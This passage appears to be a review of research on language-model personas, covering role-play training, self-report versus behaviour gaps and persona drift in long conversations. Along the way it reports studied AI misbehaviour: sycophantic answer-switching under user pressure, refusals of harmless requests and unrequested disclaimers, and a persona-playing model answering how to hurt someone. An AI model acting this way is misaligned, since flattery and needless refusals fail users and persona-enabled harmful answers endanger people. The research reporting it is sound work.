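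It is less clear whether training improved character fidelity. CoSER scores this separately, and the score was 37.4 before training and 37.5 after. The model's gains were in how human the character seemed and in the story's consistency and quality. In the two other models the researchers trained, fidelity rose by nearly 4 points. Human raters preferred the trained models to the untrained ones 70% of the time, but they didn't compare training with and without reasoning, so their preference doesn't show what reasoning contributed.

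Other researchers are working on the same idea. *Character-R1* (2026) describes rewards that a program can check, which should be harder to exploit than scores given by another model. *CRPO* (2026) separates the reward for completing the task from the reward for style, and reports better results than previous methods.

### How much the answers vary

None of these scores would show whether Marta gives credit on one run and refuses it on the next, because both replies get high marks if they sound like her. Two studies outside role-play come closer to measuring this kind of variation, though neither is about personality.

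*Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and Weigang, 2026) presents a method called TraCE-LLM. Five models answered 135 multiple-choice questions in three prompt styles, five times each, for a total of 10,125 observations. The same five models then scored each explanation from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and for originality. Depth scores varied less, with a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) between 0.12 and 0.18 for every model, compared with 0.18 to 0.54 for originality.

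Part of the gap comes from dividing the standard deviation by the mean. Depth scores averaged about 8 and originality scores about 6, so the same spread looks larger for originality. The standard deviations themselves were fairly close for four of the five models (1.03 and 1.14 for GPT-4o mini, for example), and Grok 3 mini's originality scores varied less than its depth scores. Only GPT-4.1 nano's originality scores varied much more than its depth scores. These figures also combine different questions and prompt styles, so they don't isolate the variation between repeated answers to one question.

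A more basic problem is that the model judges' scores had almost no relationship with human scores. When three people scored 135 of the explanations using the same definitions, the rank correlations between their scores and the models' were −0.02 for depth and −0.01 for originality. The people agreed moderately well with one another about depth, and so did the models. Brom and colleagues sensibly conclude that the models' scores are useful for comparing models but can't replace human judgment. The quality that stayed steady may be something that model judges, but not people, recognize as depth.

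Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured variation between runs directly, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains in a model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. A model that always picks the same wrong option has only bias, while one that picks a different option each time has high variance. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. In the terms used for traits, this is closer to instability than to incoherence.

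This share rose as models reasoned for longer. Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions may both take more reasoning and produce more erratic answers. The researchers therefore compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. The answers with longer reasoning still had the higher share, although accuracy was about the same. But when the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, the share fell slightly for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Part of the link may therefore come from uncertainty about how to proceed, which could make a model both write more and give more varied answers.

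These results don't show that reasoning makes a character unstable. They concern errors, and there is no correct answer to whether Marta should give credit, so her bias is undefined. Variance can also become a larger share of error without the answers varying more. If reasoning reduced a model's squared bias from 3 to 1 and left its variance at 1, variance would rise from 1/4 to 1/2 of the total error, although the answers varied as much as before and the total error had halved.

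In one part of the study, Hägele and colleagues gave models open-ended safety questions that didn't require a correct answer, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Answers differed more in meaning on questions that prompted longer reasoning. Of their results, this one bears most directly on dispositions, but some questions may simply invite both more thought and a wider range of reasonable answers.

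### Whether the character carries over

A model might play Marta convincingly and steadily but show her thrift only when someone asks for credit. Ji and colleagues tested their method on 17 characters that were not in the training data, and Qwen 7B still improved, from 2.85 to 2.91. Its skill at playing characters carried over to new ones, but the test doesn't show whether any one character's traits carry over from a conversation to a different kind of task.

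The prompt can also change the qualities a model shows while reasoning. Brom and colleagues combined accuracy, depth and originality into a profile of each model, then measured how much the profile changed across three prompts: a plain one, one that asked for reasoning, and one that warned the model its reasoning might be flawed. Grok 3 mini's profile changed four times as much as Claude 3.5 Haiku's, even though their depth scores varied by about the same amount. A model with a steady score on one quality may therefore still behave differently under different instructions.

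A direct test would have the model play Marta many times in each of three situations, at the inn, at an auction and while writing a will, both with and without reasoning. If reasoning strengthened her disposition to be thrifty, she would be thrifty more often in all three, including the two where her description doesn't say what to do. If reasoning only improved the imitation, she might sound just like an innkeeper as she complained about the price at the auction, but still bid all her money.

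## Persona instructions: self-description compared with behaviour

If a model sounds thrifty when it plays Marta but overspends at the auction, its behavior doesn't match its self-description. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues looked for such mismatches in *The Personality Illusion*. They concluded that instruction tuning steadied models' self-reports, but those reports rarely predicted behavior, and that persona prompts changed the self-reports much more than the behavior. They posted the paper in September 2025, and the abstract of a later version, which they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, draws the same conclusions.

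The finding about steadier self-reports is well supported. The claims about behavior are harder to establish with this design, and several later studies have tested them in other ways.

### What instruction tuning changed

The researchers gave the BFI to six base models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and to the tuned version of each. They also used the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts and three temperatures.

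They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates from the six trait scores how likely it is that a set of answers came from a tuned model. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, 0.74 for agreeableness and −1.20 for neuroticism. Scoring one standard deviation higher on a trait with coefficient *β* multiplies the odds by *e*^*β*, which is about 4.4 for openness. Extraversion and conscientiousness didn't clearly distinguish the two groups. They treat the coefficients as differences between the groups' averages (about 1.5 standard deviations for openness), but this is only a rough guide, because each coefficient describes what a trait adds once the other five are known.

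Tuned models' scores also varied less on every trait except agreeableness, which showed no clear difference. The paper is inconsistent about the size of the fall, giving 40.0% for the Big Five and 45.1% for self-regulation in the introduction, but 60 to 66% across traits in a caption. The mismatch is hard to explain as a difference between standard deviation and variance. A 40% fall in the standard deviation is a 64% fall in the variance (0.6² = 0.36), which fits the caption's range, but the same conversion for self-regulation gives 70%, and the caption refers to the median absolute deviation, which isn't a squared measure. The figures support a large reduction, but they place it only somewhere between two fifths and two thirds.

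Tuning also made the traits more closely related. In tuned models, all of the Big Five predicted self-regulation, neuroticism negatively and the others positively. In base models, only conscientiousness and agreeableness did. Han and colleagues compare the tuned pattern to the one in people, and most of it matches, although extraversion had the strongest link to self-regulation, and the human evidence for that link is mixed. However, the same pattern would appear if some tuned models or prompts yielded more flattering answers than others, because scores for all the desirable traits would rise together while neuroticism fell.

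### Four tasks from psychology

To test behavior, the researchers used 12 tuned models: the six small ones and six large ones, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The four tasks gave five measures, because the honesty task has two:

| Task | What the model does | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Card game | Chooses how many of 32 face-down cards to turn over; a bad card costs points and ends the game | Risk-taking |
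| Association test | Assigns one of two social groups, such as "Black" or "White", to words like "peace" and "hostile" | Stereotyping |
| Factual questions | Answers in one word, rates its confidence from 0 to 10, then sees its answer and rates its confidence again | Overconfidence, and how far the two ratings differ |
| Moral dilemmas | Answers yes or no, then answers again after a user has argued for the opposite | Sycophancy, the share of answers that switch |

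These are simplified versions of the human tasks, and some may not measure a disposition well. In the card game, the model states in advance how many cards it will take, and the prompt tells it to score as many points as possible. If 31 cards each add 10 points and the remaining card subtracts 250, the expected total is highest for six or seven cards. A model that follows the instruction and does the arithmetic will choose one of those numbers, however cautious or reckless it might otherwise be.

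Answering habits can also distort results from the dilemmas. A model that answers "yes" to everything never switches, so it would look immune to pressure. Meyer and colleagues found that such habits affect behavioral tasks as much as questionnaires. When they balanced the tasks so the risky option was sometimes A and sometimes B, models' choices were no longer consistent with one another. A weak link between self-report and behavior can therefore result from a poor measure of behavior.

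### Links in both directions

For each trait and task, Han and colleagues took a prediction from human research, for example that extraverted people take more risks. They then checked whether each model's trait and task scores varied together as predicted across its runs.

About 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those went in the same direction as in humans, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The published percentages work out to roughly 44 matches out of 85 significant links.

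If self-reports and behavior were unrelated, only about 5% of the links should have been significant. The two therefore moved together more often than expected by chance, but not in the way they do in people. The system prompt may be one cause. Adding "You are a helpful assistant" might raise a model's self-rated conscientiousness and also change how many cards it turns over, in a direction that depends on the model. The analysis allowed for differences between prompts and between temperatures, but it's hard to do this accurately with only three prompts and three temperatures.

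The largest models came closer to the human pattern. Counting all links, significant or not, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched the human direction 64% of the time, GPT-4o 68% and Qwen3 235B 82%. The small Llama and Qwen models matched it 43 to 50% of the time. Only Qwen3 235B's result was clearly above chance. With 12 independent models, there is about a one in four chance that at least one would get such a result by luck.

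Pooling the models also hid a difference between small and large ones. Higher agreeableness went with less sycophancy in the small models (a coefficient of −10.5) but with more in the large ones (6.6), as the researchers expected from human studies. Both results were significant, yet the coefficient for all 12 models together was 0.9 and indistinguishable from zero.

### Trait scores that hardly vary

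There is a more basic problem with looking for these links within one model. A correlation needs variation, and a tuned model's trait scores vary little from run to run. Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. If a trait and a behavior correlate at *r* in a full population, the correlation in a group whose trait scores are less spread out is

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

where *u* is the group's standard deviation divided by the population's. This assumes that the same relationship between trait and behavior holds in both.

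If trait scores have a standard deviation of 0.65 in people and 0.16 in one model, the ratio *u* is about 0.25, and a correlation of 0.20 in people would be expected to fall to 0.05 in the model. With 27 independent runs, a correlation has to reach about 0.38 to be distinguishable from zero. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.05 would take around 3,000 runs.

Even with 3,000 runs, the correlation between a model's self-ratings and its behaviour might not show whether it describes itself accurately. Differences between people's scores mostly reflect lasting differences between the people, whereas differences between runs of one model come from the prompt, the temperature and chance. For example, a cautious model might rate its caution between 4.4 and 4.6 and always turn over five to seven cards. Its self-description would be accurate, but there is no reason to expect it to turn over five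 cards in the same runs in which it rates itself 4.6, so the correlation could easily be zero.

The near-even split between human and non-human directions therefore shows only that small changes in a model's self-report don't predict small changes in its behavior, not that models describe themselves wrongly. Researchers can get around this problem by using a persona to change the trait score by a large amount, or by comparing different models.

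### An agreeable persona

Han and colleagues tried the first of these with two personas. One was agreeable ("You are a character who is agreeable, supportive, compassionate") and the other was disciplined and goal-oriented. They phrased each in three ways taken from earlier research, with three sets of adjectives per phrasing. They then tested how well they could tell from the models' answers whether a persona was present.

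For the agreeable persona, the paper's main coefficient was 3.95 for self-reported agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy. An extra standard deviation of agreeableness therefore multiplied the odds that the answers came from the persona by about 52, compared with 1.03 for sycophancy. The disciplined persona similarly raised self-reported self-regulation (coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9, depending on the phrasing) and conscientiousness even more (4.2 to 4.8), but it didn't clearly change risk-taking in the card game.

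Persona instructions affected self-description and behaviour very differently, but the self-description test was easier. A model told that it is compassionate and cooperative needs only reading comprehension to agree that it is kind. The prompt doesn't indicate whether the model should change its mind about a moral dilemma. A compassionate character might even be less willing to abandon an answer that protects someone.

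The prediction that it would give in has little support from research on people. Much of the research the paper cites for it is about how people try to make a good impression in job interviews, and one study is about agreeableness and the ability to understand other people's thoughts. Neither topic is very close to abandoning a moral judgment because someone disagrees.

If the link in people is real but weak, the results may not contradict it. Suppose agreeableness and conformity correlate at 0.1 in people, and the persona raises agreeableness by two standard deviations. We would expect conformity to rise by 0.2 standard deviations. The measured coefficients for sycophancy ranged from −0.05 to 0.32 across the three phrasings, and at least one was highly significant. With a single measure as the predictor, these coefficients roughly equal the shift in standard deviations. So the results are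 compatible with no effect, or with one as small as the effect in people might be.

A fairer test would use a persona that bears directly on the task, such as someone who usually comes round to other people's opinions. If the model still didn't switch its answers more often, the claim that personas change only self-descriptions would be much stronger. (PERSIST's clinical and virtuous personas changed self-ratings too, but that study had no behavioral tasks. Personas may also have more influence when a model makes decisions for a character in a story.)

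### Comparing one model with another

The other way to avoid the restricted range is to compare models and check whether those that describe themselves as more cautious also behave more cautiously. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, made this comparison with items written for language models, so that a mismatch between self-description and behaviour couldn't be blamed on statements about parties or moods. The items cover habits such as refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested disclaimers.

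The 25 models answered 300 items 30 times each. Their answers to the directly worded items sorted into five groups, which held up when Contreras split the data in half or left out any one developer, apart from one group that depended heavily on OpenAI's models. The models also wrote 2,500 replies to everyday requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these replies, and three language models acting as judges rated all of them. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

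| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user, engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgment) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |

Guardedness is the most informative trait. People and AI judges largely agreed about which models were guarded, so there were real differences to detect, but the models' self-reports didn't reflect them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Self-reported verbosity had the highest correlation with human ratings (0.40), though with 25 models that is only borderline significant. Its correlation with the number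 of words in the replies was only 0.12.

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18), which rules out a strong relationship on average. It doesn't quite rule out a correlation as modest as the one between a broad trait and a single act in people. But these ratings were pooled over 20 different requests, so they should match an accurate self-report better than a single act would.

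The questionnaire format may partly explain the mismatch between self-description and behavior. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario and offered four options. For the same habits, models' rankings on these items were almost uncorrelated with their rankings on the ordinary items (average correlation −0.07). Two kinds of self-report that disagree this much can't both predict behavior well.

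In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models' self-reports with the advice the models give. They rewrote statements from human questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness as statements about advice, such as recommending that upset people put themselves in the other person's shoes. They then turned each statement into realistic dilemmas with two possible actions. After human reviewers checked the dilemmas, 2,262 remained, and ten people chose the better action in each.

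In one dilemma, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, before the user can check their savings or work schedule. All ten people preferred to wait, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

To compare advice with self-reports, the researchers used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because in one-sided cases even a cautious adviser might sensibly recommend acting fast. Every model placed itself in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. This is only weak evidence of a contradiction, because the middle of the rating scale and an even split of recommendations don't represent the same level of impulsiveness, and how often a model recommends acting fast depends on how tempting the dilemmas make it. Comparing how the models rank on self-reports and advice gives better evidence, and the self-reports often failed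 to predict which models would give more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice.

The advice was very repeatable. Even on dilemmas that divided people evenly, a model's 20 answers agreed with one another more than 90% of the time on average. Although the researchers prevented hedging by telling the models to commit to one action, and didn't reword the dilemmas, this is a clear case of steady behavior that a questionnaire failed to predict. Models from different developers also agreed with one another at least 83% of the time, which makes prediction harder because a questionnaire can't distinguish models by their advice if they nearly all give the same advice.

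### Asking about intentions

Kocielnik and colleagues, whose team includes the researchers behind *The Personality Illusion*, suspected that the Big Five were too broad, so they also asked models what they intended to do in each task. This approach draws on the *theory of planned behavior* from psychology. In people, such intentions correlate with behavior at about 0.47.

Each questionnaire concerned one of two opposite policies, such as avoiding losses or seeking gains. The models did the task either in the same conversation or in a new one. These are the correlations for the question type that best fitted each task:

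| Task | Same conversation | New conversation | New conversation, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 0.22 | 0.12 | No clear change |
| Moral dilemmas (sycophancy) | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
| Confidence ratings (honesty) | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Association test (bias) | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

For sycophancy, the link between self-report and behavior disappeared when the questionnaire was no longer in the model's context. Self-reports were fairly similar in the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but behavior was not (−0.02). Kocielnik and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which a model that evaluates a policy tends to adopt it without being told to. On this account, the questionnaire acts as a mild instruction and appears accurate because it changed the behavior it was supposed to predict.

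The honesty result is more promising because a model's attitude to reporting its confidence still predicted how it reported confidence in a separate conversation. On the association test, models that reported a stronger intention to avoid bias gave *more* stereotyped answers. The researchers see this reversal as support for the theory because people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. But anyone using the questionnaire to choose a less biased model would tend to choose a more biased one.

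The personas were 30 short character descriptions, chosen to be diverse. They made self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but they did not create a link between self-report and behavior in any model that lacked one. In the two models that already had a link in separate conversations, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, personas weakened it. For Qwen3 235B, which had come closest to the human pattern in Han and colleagues' study, the link fell from 0.72 in the same conversation to −0.14 in separate ones.

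Restricted range may still have affected the results, since the personas increased the spread of self-reports in only half of the combinations. But the same design detected the link for honesty, so it can pick up strong relationships. Together with Contreras's comparison, these results are good evidence that broad self-descriptions poorly predict what current models do, which the original experiment couldn't establish by itself.

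### Models that reason first

Han and colleagues tested no reasoning models, and they list this as a limitation. A model that thinks before rating itself might describe itself more accurately. In *Can Reasoning Models Think Their Way Out of Sycophancy?*, haliseker repeated part of the experiment on two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, one based on Qwen and one on Llama. Both wrote hundreds of words of reasoning about each questionnaire item, but the correlation between self-rated agreeableness and sycophancy was about −0.02 in each.

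If those correlations come from the 27 combinations of settings, as the design suggests, they are too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. A true correlation anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.36 could produce such a result. The comparison between the two models is no stronger evidence, though it conflicts with the self-reports. The Llama model rated itself as more agreeable than the other model did (3.55 against 3.31) but switched its answers less often (12% against 31%).

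The models switched their answers every time on some dilemmas and never on others, and they switched most on those where their first answers had already varied between runs. Their apparent disposition to please may therefore be partly uncertainty about hard questions. They also seldom mentioned pleasing the user in their reasoning. In 73% of the switches, the model gave a new ethical argument for the opposite answer, for instance by moving from saving the most lives to respecting each person's rights.

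Contreras's 25 models included reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1, and the overall gap remained. That is better evidence than results from two small distilled models, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. To do that, researchers would need to compare the same models with reasoning turned on and off.

### Induced traits and test performance

*A Systematic Analysis of the Impact of Persona Steering on LLM Capabilities* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) found large changes in how well models did on some benchmarks. This appears to contradict the claim that personas barely affect behavior, but the study didn't use persona prompts. The researchers identified neurons (small computing units inside the network) that were more active on text expressing a high or low level of a trait, then strengthened some and suppressed others while the model ran. This gave ten conditions, one for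 the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait.

In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, all ten conditions raised the average score on an instruction-following test, by 10.9 to 15.1 percentage points, but lowered the average score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning problems. Low extraversion lowered the BBH average most, by 39.5 points. In a separate comparison of Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the effects on reasoning and math were largest at 7 billion parameters and much smaller at 14 billion.

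High and low extraversion are opposites, so if both make a model worse at reasoning, the shared part of the effect can't come from how extraverted the model is. Interfering with the neurons may be enough to cause it. haliseker found something similar when trying to reduce sycophancy by changing a model's internal activity. On one borderline dilemma, the intended change, its exact opposite and a random change all made the model switch more often.

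The differences between the two ends of a trait are more relevant to personality. Averaged over models and benchmarks, high openness beat low openness by 11.2 points and high extraversion beat low extraversion by 10.4, while low neuroticism did slightly better than high. Chen and colleagues report that 14 of 19 comparisons matched the direction found in people, which would happen by chance about 3% of the time if the comparisons were independent. But the match rates they report for individual traits are inconsistent with that total. Openness and conscientiousness each have a rate of 87.5%, which requires at least seven matches out of eight, so these two traits would account for all 14 matches and leave none for neuroticism, which has a reported rate of 57.1%.

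These results don't overturn *The Personality Illusion*, because they involve a different manipulation and a different outcome. Avoiding company is a sign of introversion in a way that solving fewer reasoning problems isn't. Altering the same number of randomly chosen neurons would be a useful control. If that also improved instruction-following and damaged reasoning, the changes would have little to do with personality.

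## Assigned personas over long conversations

Most of the persona prompts described so far had to work for only one answer or a short task. A tutor or a companion app needs a model to stay in character for much longer. *Persona drift* occurs when a model gradually moves away from its assigned or default character during a conversation.

A model can drift from its assigned persona even while the persona prompt remains in its input. In most chat software, the prompt stays at the top of the input but makes up a smaller share of the text as the conversation grows. A 200-word persona description is half of a 400-word input but only 1% of a 20,000-word one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase et al., 2026) describes the hypothesis that models give the prompt less weight as other text accumulates. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites an early experiment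 in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself.

### Tolkien's characters in longer conversations

In the Tolkien experiment by Kovač and colleagues, the best model's rank-order correlation between conversation topics was 0.43. When the personas were 50 real people, it was 0.50. The researchers compared these results with two long-term studies of people, in which the correlation was 0.57 between the ages of 10 and 12 and 0.66 between 20 and 28. A high correlation should have been easier for the models to achieve, because only the topic changed between their conversations, whereas the people were measured years apart.

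Those conversations had only three messages before the questionnaire. When the researchers extended them to 43 messages for the best model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, the correlation fell from 0.42 to about 0.16. Yet each character's own priorities stayed in much the same order from topic to topic.

Both results make sense if the characters became more alike, which a further analysis confirmed. Suppose that Gandalf and Gollum both end up putting benevolence first and power last. Each has steady priorities, but they now differ so little on benevolence that a change of topic can reverse their order. (Conversation history doesn't always make answers less steady, since it steadied the largest models' self-ratings in PERSIST.)

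### A hundred rounds of dialogue

*Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025) studied much longer conversations. Seven models, including Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 30B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, played eight fictional characters, such as the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000. The system prompt described the persona, and each dialogue ran for more than 100 rounds, longer than 99.99% of the conversations in a large collection of real chats.

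In the persona-directed dialogues, a user interviewed the character with questions such as "What is your favorite book or author?" In the goal-oriented dialogues, the user made ordinary requests taken from real conversations, such as asking for a shortbread recipe or help with a four-day trip to Lyon.

The researchers cut each dialogue off at ten points, from the very beginning to the end, and added the same test questions at each point. These included a personality interview based on the Big Five Inventory, questions about the character's life, general tasks and harmful requests. Another language model scored most of the answers. It also rated every reply in the dialogues for knowledge of the character, style and staying in role. (One of the researchers checked 250 of the scores and found substantial agreement.)

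All three dialogue ratings fell as the conversations went on, and faster in the goal-oriented dialogues. The ratings alone could be misleading, because a model playing a vampire has few chances to show the character's personality while giving a shortbread recipe. The personality interview avoids this problem because its questions were the same at every point. The characters' trait scores still moved away from their correct values and towards those of the same model without a persona, particularly after goal-oriented dialogues.

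The wording of the replies changed in the same direction. At the start, software found many word patterns that distinguished a model's replies in character from its ordinary ones, such as "Magnificent" when Gemini played the boastful Gaston. By the end, the number of these patterns had fallen by 41%, and phrases typical of the default assistant, such as "As an AI", had become more common.

This return to the default had some benefits. Models playing a character were at first more willing to fulfil harmful requests than models without a persona, but the difference shrank over the conversation. When playing Lestat, Gemma 3 27B initially answered a question about how to hurt someone, but refused to answer the same question after 102 rounds.

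A plausible reason for the decline is that the model imitates its own earlier replies. After fifty recipes and travel plans, most of the text attributed to Lestat sounds like an assistant, and the next reply continues in that voice. This would also explain why interviews about the character slowed the decline, since they fill the history with replies in the character's voice. Running out of space can't explain the decline, because even the longest dialogues were well within the amount of text each model can process. Larger models declined less, but even the largest declined significantly.

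### Steady self-ratings and fading behavior

*Stable Personas* separates what a model says about its character from how it behaves. Seven models, including GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, played people with high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms and talked about their working day with a neutral partner. At turns 6, 12 and 18, each model filled in a 12-item symptom questionnaire about itself. Three of the seven models also served as observers. Without seeing the persona instructions, they rated the conversation so far using the observer version. Both scales run from 0 to 36:

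| Persona | Rated by | Turn 6 | Turn 12 | Turn 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High symptoms | The model itself | 28.2 | 28.4 | 28.4 |
| High symptoms | Observers | 17.5 | 15.3 | 14.0 |
| Moderate symptoms | The model itself | 16.8 | 17.1 | 16.8 |
| Moderate symptoms | Observers | 13.2 | 11.7 | 10.8 |
| None assigned | Observers | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.8 |

The observers' ratings of the high-symptom persona fell by 3.5 points, about a tenth of the scale, while the self-ratings hardly changed. The observers' ratings fell by 5.5 points for GPT 5.1 but only 1.6 for Claude. At turn 18, the persona was still much closer to where it had started than to the model's default.

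A model can keep describing itself as before because answering a questionnaire is easier than acting in character, as it was with the agreeable persona in *The Personality Illusion*. To answer whether Marta dislikes giving credit, the model only has to read the relevant line in the prompt. But when a guest walks out without paying, the model has to bring up the debt without any mention of credit to prompt it. A steady self-rating therefore shows that the model can still find and apply the description, but not that the description still shapes its behavior when nobody asks about it.

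The ratings may also have fallen without any change in the model's tendency to act in character. *Stable Personas* suggests that the conversation may have moved to subjects that gave the character fewer occasions to be distracted or forgetful, and that a partner who asked only brief, neutral questions may have done little to provoke such behavior. A later study from the same project, *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026), supports this. Observers' ratings of a student with high symptoms fell by 4.0 points out of 36 in unscripted conversations but by only 0.1 in scripted ones.

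The decline probably looks smaller than it was because the observers rated all the text so far, so the early, more expressive turns still counted at turn 18. If each rating was a simple average over that text, turns 13 to 18 alone would have scored about 11.4 (3 × 14.0 − 2 × 15.3), 6 points below the first six turns.

Leins and colleagues, from the same group, avoided this by having observers rate each four-turn segment separately. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played students with moderate or high ADHD symptoms who told a friend about their school day. Over 28 turns, the average rating fell from 27.5 to 7.6 on a scale from 0 to 54, a drop of more than a third of the scale. The longer conversations and different questionnaire may also have contributed to the drop being larger than in the earlier study.

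### Characters that kept their identity

In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in what characters said about themselves. They took 40 stories and scripts, stopped each one past the middle, and had models continue it by playing the main characters. Each character had a card describing its values, speech, relationships, private knowledge and goals. Six models, again including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played all 40 stories.

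The researchers interviewed the characters at five points in each story, and another model graded the answers against the card. Every model averaged between 87 and 96 out of 100 for knowledge, relationships and traits, and the median change over the story was zero.

The researchers also tested whether the cards affected what the characters did. At each important choice, they removed the card, kept the story so far and had the model choose again. A judge model placed the actions chosen with and without the card on a five-step scale: giving way, holding back, pressing on, openly opposing someone, or crossing a line by means such as force, threats or deception. It also marked which steps the card supported.

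At about three quarters of the choices, the models chose an action that the card supported even without seeing the card. At the rest, the persona determined the action 54 to 68% of the time in five of the models and 36% of the time in Gemini 3.7 Flash. In one story, for example, a shopkeeper's daughter named Sela investigated and confronted people when the model had her card, but waited or approached cautiously without it.

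These percentages may understate the persona's influence, because the model wrote the earlier part of the story with the card in place, and everything Sela said and did there remains when the card is removed for one choice. But the researchers excluded characters that did poorly in the interviews, from 17% of them with GPT-5.5 to 34% with Qwen3.7-Plus, so the percentages cover only the personas that did better.

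A character could give good interview answers even when its card had little effect on its choices. The correlation between a character's trait score and how often the card changed its actions ranged from −0.22 to 0.09 across models. One character, Isolde, affirmed in every interview that her own supremacy mattered more than any moral restraint, but then backed away from a forceful act that her card called for. The model also backed away when it was not given the card.

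More generally, when a card called for a transgression, the character did something milder 20% of the time. Only seven of the 240 continuations ended with a character achieving a goal, while 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. The models' default caution seems to have limited what their characters did, even though the characters could still describe themselves accurately.

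Zhang and colleagues tracked the interviews over time but pooled the choices from all stages of the stories. The stable interview scores are therefore comparable to the stable self-ratings in *Stable Personas*, and they don't rule out a decline in persona-consistent behavior.

### When the situation changes

*PTCBENCH* tests how models respond to new circumstances, whereas drift is a change that nothing in the conversation calls for. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) told models that they were in one of six places, such as a bar or an office, or that they had just gone through one of six life events, such as a marriage, a divorce or the loss of a job. The models answered the NEO-FFI, a Big Five questionnaire with a maximum score of 60 per trait, before and after being told this.

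Adding a sentence about a divorce to GPT-4o-mini's prompt lowered its extraversion score by 10.3 points and raised its neuroticism score by 11.6. Each trait has 12 items rated on a five-point scale, so the rise in neuroticism is nearly a full point per item. One sentence about circumstances can therefore change a model's trait scores substantially. This isn't necessarily a failure, because the prompt told the model to consider its situation, and a recently divorced person might well report more worry and less cheerfulness.

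The researchers also gave GPT-4o-mini preset personalities. Its average extraversion was 52.5 when the prompt asked for a high level and 20.9 when it asked for a low one. After a divorce, the high score fell by 3.3 and the low score rose by 0.7, so the instruction affected extraversion far more than the divorce did.

Yu and colleagues conclude that high presets restrain change and low ones amplify it. The limits of the scale could produce much of this pattern, as with the larger models' steadier self-ratings in PERSIST. The neuroticism results also fit this explanation. The low preset rose by up to 6.2 points after a divorce, and the high one fell by 2.7.

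The software around a model made a large difference. GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness score typically fell by about 2 points in places such as the home, but by nearly 20 in several places when the model ran inside AutoGen, a framework for building AI agents.

The comparisons with people are less reliable because the paper's text and its table of average effects seem to contradict each other. According to the text, divorce lowered two of Claude Sonnet 4's traits by more than 12 points each and raised its neuroticism by over 14. In the table, the average effect of divorce is 0.07 for Claude, 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.05 for people.

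### Why the studies disagree

The studies of long conversations differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Where the persona text was | What the conversation was about | What the researchers measured | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | In the system prompt | Interviews or ordinary requests | Replies, and answers to fixed questions | Decline, faster with requests |
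| *Stable Personas* | In the persona instructions | A working day | Self-ratings | None |
| *Stable Personas* | In the persona instructions | A working day | Symptoms that observers noticed | Decline |
| Leins and colleagues | In the system prompt, sometimes with reminders | A school day | Symptoms that observers noticed | Steep decline, slower with reminders |
| Zhang and colleagues | In every prompt to the character | A story with conflicting goals | Interview answers | None |

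One possible explanation is that a persona lasts only while its description is in the model's context. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) reports what happened when a personal agent accidentally stopped receiving its description. The agent, called Paul, ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and carried out automated checks between conversations. One day it answered its user's greeting as though Paul were someone else. The software had sent the persona description only at the start of the session, so on later turns the model received the conversation history without it.

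Fraile Navarro reproduced the fault. When the software sent the persona only once, the fault appeared in 37 of 40 sessions after between 1 and 15 automated checks, and one check was as damaging as fifteen. When the software sent the persona on every turn, the fault appeared in none of 20 sessions. Another 20 sessions also left the persona out of later turns, but replaced the automated checks with a conversation that often referred to Paul. The agent never treated Paul as someone else in these sessions, so the conversation history could maintain the persona for a while.

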